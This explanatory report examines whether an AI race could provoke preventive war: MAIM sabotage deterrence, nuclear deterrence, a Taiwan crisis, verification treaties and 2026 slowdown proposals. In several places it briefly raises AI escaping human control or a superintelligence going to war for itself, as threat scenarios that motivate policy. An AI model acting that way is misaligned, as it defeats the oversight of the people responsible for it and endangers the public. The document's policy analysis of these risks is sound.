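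Suppose they put those chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, which makes the overall chance of being trampled 10%, and that attacking American data centres would certainly stop the project but carry an 8% risk of an equally disastrous nuclear war. Attacking would then look slightly safer than waiting. If the leaders came to think the United States had only a 20% chance of misusing its advantage, waiting would carry a 5% risk and be the better choice. Waiting would also be better if the attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the project, because the total risk from attacking would then be about 13%.

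Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the usual reasons to doubt such a war would happen are weaker for AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he points out that the Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to build confidence. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a government might think it had to act before it could learn much about its rival's plans.

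*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after someone had developed an AGI. Participants who thought the first country to have AGI would gain a big advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The result suggests that belief in a winner-takes-all race makes people less patient, though an aggressive response need not be a military one.

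### How racing could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A nuclear-armed rival would then see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished.

A state could race to build superintelligence without much risk of war if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then those rivals wouldn't be racing. It could try to hide its progress, but the project would need enormous amounts of power, many chips and a large staff, which are hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. If rivals can steal the research,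 as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project, the leader funds their progress as well as its own, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

Winning the race would bring new dangers. If the winners lost control of a machine that could defeat any army, it would be about as dangerous to them as a rival's victory. The few people who did control it could also use it at home, perhaps to carry out a coup, so an American project could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

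Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't attack first. It also assumes that the US government would use its lead for this, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

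Katzke and Futerman think governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore expects to do better by holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will.

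But this result depends on winning being worth very little. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would have to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back in order to hold back itself. If it were worth 11, the state would do better by racing whatever the other did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader confident of controlling a superintelligence might well value winning that highly. Katzke and Futerman's argument should therefore persuade leaders who fear what they are building much more than leaders who don't. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

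### Deterrence by sabotage

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, probably with cyberattacks but if necessary by bombing data centres. States would expect this, so they wouldn't try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

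The threat only works if governments can see how far a rival's project has got. Katzke and Futerman think governments could, because satellites can spot huge data centres. But a satellite image doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. Brundage doubts that outward signs alone could distinguish military work from civilian work, and Rendall and colleagues note that even direct tests of an AI's abilities are imprecise.

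These errors could start a war. Suppose a country carries out 20 large training runs a year, and one of them crosses the threshold that would justify sabotage. A rival's spies detect 90% of the runs that cross it but also raise a false alarm about 10% of the others. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a harmless project.

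Each state also has to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI research has no obvious point at which it becomes a bid for dominance. Developers already use their models to help build better ones. If they did this more, one government might see it as ordinary business and another as the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

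Brundage accepts military threats as a last resort against a state that has broken agreed safety standards, and distinguishes this from attacking a project that has broken no known rule. Agreed standards would make sabotage less likely to lead to war. But rivals would have to negotiate the standards first, and MAIM is attractive largely because it seems to work without an agreement.

The threat also requires facilities that rivals can damage. Iran's strikes on Amazon showed that data centres are easy to hit, but a developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research institute, suggests in the Perry World House collection that countries could protect AI projects with stronger defences, deception and spare capacity. MAIM would fail if these measures worked well, but if states left their data centres exposed to preserve MAIM, terrorists could attack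 them too.

Mueller also explains why defences might not deter small attacks. A government won't send an army against a target it will probably miss, but it may try a cheap cyberattack with very little chance of success. Countries might therefore sabotage each other constantly without stopping anyone's progress, and each incident could escalate.

A more basic difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is that under MAIM a state has to attack before its rival has harmed anyone, whereas a nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate. The state has to act on evidence that may be wrong, even if the rival has nuclear weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects this reliance on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

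### Why an attack may be unlikely

James Fearon, whose model explains why there is usually a deal that both rivals prefer to war, doubts that AI would give a decisive advantage over a country with nuclear weapons. In an essay in the same collection, he points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States but is still quite secure against invasion. An attacker would risk losing cities, however good its tanks or drones were.

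To remove that risk, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of parts would have to work in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The other side could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose some of its moves at random.

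A perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough either, because an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI would have little reason to fear conquest, and so little reason to start a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and cite the suggestion that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how people could defeat them. Fearon admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but he thinks writers can't discuss policy usefully if they can imagine a machine with any power at all.

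Fearon's argument is most convincing about the first years after a breakthrough, because states would still need time to manufacture and test even a brilliantly designed weapon and train people to use it. It is less reassuring about a crisis, when leaders might fear a first strike that wouldn't work. Fearon accepts that such fears could make a crisis more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think weaker states that are losing ground might also automate retaliation, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

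In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for judging when states would attack over AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. This makes sense because a state that already had AGI would know what it could do and might have new weapons to protect itself, while a state without it would have to risk nuclear war over a technology that might fall short of expectations.

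Mueller gives another reason why China might not attack. Its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal what they could and try to use the technology better than the Americans did. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives them some reason to. But Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power after its AlphaGo program mastered Go. An attack meant for the American government could therefore begin with a company that had no military plans.

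Rendall and colleagues think politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make preventive war less likely but leave them unprepared for an AI that escaped control. This attitude may not last long if AI keeps solving famous problems. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

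### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If China feared that the United States was about to win the race, it could try to interrupt American progress by blockading the island or damaging those factories, which could be easier than attacking the United States itself. The United States might still go to war in response. Rendall and colleagues conclude that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

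American restrictions on chip sales to China slow its AI companies, but they also mean that China would lose less if Taiwan's best factories closed. The United States has repeatedly loosened the restrictions, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. These sales give China more reason to keep the factories running, but also more computing power for a race.

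An attack on Taiwan's chip factories would be a poor way to stop an American project that was nearly finished, since the chips already in American data centres would keep working. It would make more sense to a government that expected the race to last for years. China would also lose the factories if it destroyed them. Its claim to Taiwan is much older than the competition over AI, so AI is more likely to add to an existing reason for war than to be the only one.

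AI could also make China more confident of winning a war over Taiwan. Fearon suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack, though the United States could make its missiles harder to find. His argument about nuclear deterrence applies less to Taiwan, because the island has no nuclear weapons and depends on American willingness to fight for it. Mueller adds that even if a war over Taiwan began for reasons unrelated to AI, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it.

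### Treaties and verified limits

John Draper and Elias Carayannis have proposed a universal peace treaty to abolish war before anyone builds a superintelligence. They worry that if war is still normal when a superintelligence appears, a state might use it to conquer the world, or the superintelligence might go to war for itself.

Governments have made similar promises before. Germany, Italy and Japan all signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as a tool of national policy, and all three had invaded other countries by 1939. The UN Charter already bans most uses of force. A new treaty might make aggression more embarrassing, but it wouldn't reassure a government that expected its rival to become strong enough to ignore treaties.

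A limit on AI development would address that fear more directly. Katzke and Futerman explain that arms control often fails because inspectors either see too little to catch cheating or so much that they learn military secrets. Arms control works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and isn't part of the everyday economy. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

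At the end of 2026, it looks doubtful that states could recognize a project to build superintelligence from the outside. The most capable models are commercial products that developers also use to build their successors, so such a project could look much like a software company with many customers. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to find out what its computers were doing.

Brundage suggests that inspectors could account for how a country uses its computing power. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips, and inspectors can confirm what 950,000 of them are doing. If a banned project would need 200,000 chips for a year, it would take four years on the remaining 50,000. The inspectors wouldn't need to learn every company's secrets to know that a quick, hidden breakthrough was unlikely.

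But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. If the banned project came to need only 50,000 chips for a year, a country could finish it in a quarter of the time. Governments would therefore have to lower such a treaty's limits repeatedly or use the time it gained to make superintelligence safer.

A state could also keep developing AI while promising not to dominate other states. Patell and Guest point out that the penalty for breaking such a promise might seem large today but small compared with what the state could gain from overwhelming power. A new president could also have different intentions. Other countries might not be able to punish a broken promise later, and American voters might not want to. One option they consider is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that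 govern a model's behaviour, though a government could rewrite those rules. Even so, the earlier example shows that a promise can prevent an attack without being fully convincing, as long as it makes waiting look safer than war.

Safety research may be easier to agree on, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to AI alignment in the same way. Sharing them wouldn't remove the fear that a rival might build an obedient superintelligence and use it for conquest.

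*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against other countries' military AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This could make an attack less worthwhile, but it would also weaken deterrence by sabotage, which works only if AI projects are vulnerable.

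### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would include outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

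The proposals are relevant to war because they target automated AI research, which could suddenly make one country much stronger. Rivals can bargain more easily over a gradual change in power than a sudden one, and a gradual change would also give their governments more time to check an alarming report.

The main objection to a slowdown is that China could take the lead. In September, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and its developers produce two much stronger models a year. If a 75-day wait after each model delayed all their work by that long, they would lose about five months a year. If China didn't slow down, it would take the lead during the second year.

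The real loss would probably be smaller, because developers could do other work during the wait. A Chinese company that mostly copied American advances would also have fewer to copy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that the United States has no urgent need to race if China isn't planning to build AGI quickly. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in China's public behaviour that it is racing to superintelligence, and note that much of the lobbying about a race comes from American technology companies. But China could still have a secret programme, and it might join a race if it believed the United States had started one.

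If China overtook the United States, the danger of war might remain, because the United States would then be the one with a reason to strike before its rival got stronger. The United States could reduce this risk by making part of the slowdown depend on China slowing down too. It could begin with one 75-day wait and continue only if China let inspectors confirm a similar wait at Chinese companies. If China refused, the United States would have lost less than three months.
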